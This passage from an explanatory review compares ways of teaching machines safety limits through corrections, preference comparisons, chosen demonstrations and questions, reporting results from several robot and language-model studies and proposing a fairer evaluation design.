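In 50 simulated runs with a pendulum and two unknown weights, the learner needed 11.8 corrections on average. An alternative that also used the strength of each correction needed 240. The learner needed 11.9 when it acted on a random candidate instead of a central one, so in this small problem the choice among the remaining candidates hardly mattered.

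Unlike most work in this area, the study also tested real users. Fifteen students each played ten trials of two computer games, one with a drone and a gate and one with a robot arm and a narrow slot. A trial failed if it took more than 25 corrections or the student gave up. In both games, 89% of trials succeeded, after about 16 corrections on average. The students then taught a real robot arm to pour water into a sink while moving past it. This worked in 84% of trials, after about seven corrections on average. The researchers sealed the watering pot during the lessons so that mistakes wouldn't spill anything.

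Games failed mainly because of a push in the wrong direction, which can permanently remove the true limit from the set. If a game took 16 pushes and one bad push always ruined it, an error rate of just 0.7% per push would explain the 11% of games that failed. RLSF should tolerate mistakes better because it takes a vote among all the verdicts on a situation.

The learned limits were also incomplete. The drone's targets were all higher than the gate, so it kept approaching the top edge, where users corrected it. It learned almost nothing about the bottom edge, although it learned the top edge well, and the researchers expect that it would crash if given a target below the gate. Demonstrations have the same weakness, since they reveal a limit only where the task brings the demonstrator close to it. A learner that could ask whether a path is safe could check the bottom edge without a task that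 led there.

The study shows that people can teach a limit with a few nudges, but none of the students tried demonstrating the task or answering questions about it, so the results don't show whether nudging is easier than those methods.

### Comparing two runs

People may find it easier to say which of two runs is better than to judge either one alone. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) combined both kinds of judgment in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*. For each pair of runs, a simulated user said which was preferable and whether each was safe.

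A standard model of preferences can rank every run correctly and still get the limit wrong. Suppose an agent is allowed to cause at most 20 units of damage per run on average. It causes 10 units in 90 runs out of 100 and 150 units in the other 10, so its average of 24 breaks the limit. The comparisons show that those 10 runs are worse, but not by how much. If the model scores them at 60, the estimated average is 15 and the agent appears safe. Accidents often follow this pattern, because a robot that has hit one obstacle is likely to hit another.

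Li and colleagues correct for this by pushing the scores of unsafe runs further up. If C is the estimated cost of a run, measured from the threshold, and σ is the function that converts a score into a probability, the standard training loss for an unsafe run is −log σ(C). They change it to

−log σ(C − δ),

so that the learner is satisfied only when C is well above δ. The table shows how their method (PbCRL) did on three robot tasks, averaged over five random seeds. Each cell gives the true safety cost, followed by the reward.

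| Task | Cost allowed | Agent that knows the limit | PbCRL | Standard preference model | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 20 | 20.7 / 23.5 | 18.5 / 23.4 | 27.0 / 24.3 | 8.2 / 5.8 |
| Push an object | 35 | 36.2 / 4.8 | 34.9 / 3.2 | 41.9 / 4.1 | 20.1 / 1.1 |
| Press buttons | 40 | 38.3 / 9.0 | 37.5 / 8.7 | 50.8 / 9.0 | 4.3 / −2.0 |

The standard model exceeded the limit on all three tasks. PbCRL stayed just within it, with little loss of reward except on the pushing task. The results depended heavily on δ. A value of 1 worked best in the tests, while 2 made the agent too cautious.

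RLSF does much worse here than in its original paper, where it earned nearly as much reward on a similar goal-reaching task as an agent that knew the limit. Li and colleagues attribute its excessive caution to learning from segments. But the original experiments on reaching goals and pushing objects used a verdict on every step, because longer segments had made the agent too cautious. If the new comparison used longer segments, it tested a weaker version of RLSF, with far fewer verdicts. That may be a more realistic amount of feedback to expect from a person, but the result wouldn't be evidence that the original method fails.

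A smaller experiment in the same work is more relevant to the choice between asking and watching. One version of PbCRL learned only from a fixed collection of judged runs, while the full version also obtained verdicts on small batches of runs during training. On the goal task, with a cost limit of 20, the fixed version had a cost of 22.7 and the full version 18.5. On the pushing task, with a limit of 35, the costs were 37.5 and 34.9. The fixed collection alone came close to meeting both limits, and the added verdicts brought the agent within them. All the verdicts were free of errors, which the researchers list as a limitation.

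### Learning a limit that nobody was asked about

Many preference datasets already exist, but the people who supplied them usually weren't thinking only about safety. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, tried to extract a shared safety limit from such data. In their simulations, users want different things, such as running at different speeds, but all dislike the same unsafe behaviour. The learner gets the users' comparisons without being told what each user wanted or which choices were about safety.

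A simple approach is to learn one reward from everybody's comparisons and add it to the reward for a new task. The result depends heavily on the learned reward's weight and reflects the tastes of whoever supplied the most data. Lin and Brown instead learn a separate style of behaviour for each type of user, then let the agent switch between them to do the new task. Since every user avoided the same dangers, every style should avoid them too. Lindner and colleagues' mixtures of safe demonstrations rely on a similar idea.

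The results below are averages over six simulated environments. A reward of 1 matches that of an agent given the true limit, and a cost of 1 matches that of an agent that ignored safety.

| Evidence about safety | Reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons about safety alone | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Mixed comparisons, one learned reward at equal weight | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Mixed comparisons, separate styles (two versions) | 0.93 and 0.92 | 0.03 and 0.02 |

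The first row is closest to asking directly about the limit, although the learner didn't choose the comparisons. It did best on both measures, but the separate styles came close. That is encouraging for anyone who has old preference data but can't question the people who provided it. The method also still worked well when one user supplied ten times as much data as the others, while the single learned reward did noticeably worse with the same imbalance.

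Random errors are more worrying. When Lin and Brown flipped some of the labels, the agent became less safe but continued to do its task about as well. A designer who monitored only task performance wouldn't notice the problem.

### Asking for a demonstration

A learner can also choose which demonstrations it receives. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025), the learner picks a starting point and a goal and asks the demonstrator to travel between them.

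The learner first uses the demonstrations to draw several plausible versions of the limit. On the edge of each version, it finds the point where it is most uncertain. It then chooses a start and a goal on either side of that point, so that the shortest permitted route should touch the true limit nearby. If the edge there bulges outwards, like the side of a pillar, the start and goal go to the left and right of the bulge. Because the shape is uncertain, the learner also tries a second pair for edges that curve the other way.

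One such demonstration can give the learner as much information as many yes-or-no answers. When the limit is the only possible reason for a bend in an efficient route, the learner can tell that the route touches the limit there, and the direction of the bend shows which side is forbidden. A route around a pillar therefore traces a whole stretch of the pillar's edge, while a membership query about the same area gives one bit.

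The researchers compared their method with one that picked starts and goals at random. The table gives the share of test points that each learner classified correctly.

| Simulated robot and limit | Chosen demonstrations | Random demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, first obstacle | 99.96% | 97.88% |
| Wheeled robot, second obstacle | 100% | 99.12% |
| Wheeled robot, third obstacle | 99.56% | 94.92% |
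| Quadcopter, hourglass-shaped obstacle | 99.19% | 94.23% |

The gaps look small because most test points were far from any edge and easy for both learners. On the third obstacle, errors fell from 127 to 11 out of 2,500 test points. Nearly all of the improvement was close to the obstacle, where a robot most needs to be right.

Both learners used demonstrations and differed in who chose the start and the goal, which makes this one of the fairer comparisons between a learner that chooses its examples and one that takes whatever it is given. However, the demonstrator was an optimisation program that always took an efficient route. A nervous person who kept an extra metre away from the pillar would mislead the learner about where the safety limit is. Qiu and colleagues also let the learner propose points with an estimated chance of being safe as low as 30%. A person would refuse to start from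 inside a pond, and that refusal would answer a membership query, so a practical version should learn from refusals as well as routes.

### Who should go first?

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, combined the two sources. Their robot first learns roughly what the person wants from a few demonstrations, then asks the person to choose between pairs of trajectories it picks to be informative. They proved that, under their assumptions, demonstrations should come first. The robot can use what it learns from them to ask better questions, whereas what a person demonstrates doesn't depend on what the robot has already learned. Their work is about learning goals, but the argument applies equally well to limits.

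The number of questions that demonstrations can replace depends on the limit. Receipts up to $420 reduce the possible range of the spending limit from $1,000 to $580, which replaces only log₂(1,000/580), or about 0.8, of the ten questions. For the cleaning robot that may run for only 15 minutes a day, one demonstration could replace dozens of questions.

People can also choose the examples themselves. Someone who knows that their spending limit is $600 can teach it to the nearest dollar with two examples, by labelling $600 as acceptable and $601 as too much. With three separate caps, four examples are enough, one at all three caps and one just above each. The difference is largest for the household with one forbidden product, because a parent can point to the product, while the assistant might need almost a million questions to find it.

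This works only if the teacher knows the answer and thinks to give it. A user who has never put a number on their limit can't supply the two cases, but could probably answer the assistant's first few questions. Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting Good Teaching from Humans for Machine Learners*, found that people often don't choose the most useful examples on their own, but choose much better ones when given instructions on how to teach. One such instruction is "Show me the most expensive thing you'd be happy for me to buy, and the cheapest thing you wouldn't."

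In an earlier study, *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (2010), Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz had 24 people teach simple concepts to a humanoid robot called Simon. In one version, the robot asked no questions and learned from the examples people gave it. In the other three, it asked a question every turn, only when certain conditions were met, or only when the teacher invited one. All three versions with questions did better than the version without them, and people liked them more. The concepts were unrelated to safety, but the teachers could choose good examples, which makes this a harder test of asking questions than a comparison with randomly chosen examples.

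For a safety limit, it makes sense to let the person speak first, since they may know of an exception that the learner would never find. The learner can then ask about the cases the person didn't mention.

### Language models

In text, the most serious cases are often rare. If one message in 5,000 encourages self-harm, a random sample of 10,000 messages will contain about two examples. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI dealt with this by combining asking and watching. People labelled a mix of random messages and messages that the classifier rated as probably harmful or was unsure about. The classifier's selections supplied more of the rare cases, while the random messages could include new kinds of harm that the classifier confidently misjudged and so would never select for review.

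Newer language models can also write the questions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had models interview people about what they wanted, which they call generative active task elicitation, or GATE. The model could ask open questions or invent borderline cases. In experiments on recommending content, checking email addresses and making moral judgments, the interviews were often more informative than instructions people had written themselves or examples they had labelled. People also said the interviews took less effort and raised things they hadn't thought of. Raising overlooked issues matters most for safety limits, because a user writing instructions for a purchasing assistant may forget about gift cards, and a model trained on text about many kinds of fraud may bring them up.

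One answer to an open question such as "What would you never want me to buy?", which isn't a membership query, can settle thousands of cases. The standing rules in Yan's experiment are similarly broad. But the learner has to interpret words like "expensive" or "trustworthy", and it may need membership queries to find out where they stop applying.

Both 2026 methods for learning from preferences were also tested on a small scale with language models. Li and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on existing judgments of helpfulness and harm. A second language model preferred the trained model's responses to a reference for harmlessness 82.1% of the time, compared with 76.5% for the established method. Lin and Brown used a much simpler setting, with one question and three kinds of answer, some of them harmful. An agent that considered only its task chose a harmful answer 24% of the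 time. Their agent never did, but its reward was lower, at 0.75 compared with 0.95. In both tests, the learner used the judgments it was given rather than choosing cases to ask about, so the results don't show whether choosing cases would have helped.

### What a fair comparison would need

The tests that change only the selection of questions or demonstrations are the easiest to trust, and they consistently favour choosing them deliberately. Tests that compare whole methods are less informative because the methods also differ in how they learn. The box-pushing results, for example, don't show how a better interpretation of the demonstrations would have compared with better questions.

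The choice of test cases can also determine which method looks better. A learner that asks about boundary cases gains most near the boundary, so a learner that watches will look nearly as good if the test uses ordinary situations, but very bad if the test starts next to a trap. Both tests are legitimate. The first estimates how often the machine will go wrong in normal use, and the second shows what happens when its circumstances change.

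Experiments with real respondents are also difficult because the experimenter needs to know the right answer. In the drone game, everybody could see the gate, so it was obvious whether the drone had cleared it. Nobody can see a household's spending limit, and even the user may not know it. If the experimenter assigns participants a limit of $600, they will answer questions about $599 and $601 perfectly, which makes asking look better than it is. If participants use their own limits, their answers will be realistic, but the experimenter will have no independent standard for scoring the learner.

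One solution is to let people use their own limits and score each learner against decisions those people make later, after time to reflect and with real money at stake. Half the participants could hand over their receipts, and the other half could spend the same number of minutes answering questions. The experimenter would then count each assistant's needless requests for approval and the purchases it made that the user regretted. This study would be slower and more expensive than another simulation, but it would measure the errors people care about.
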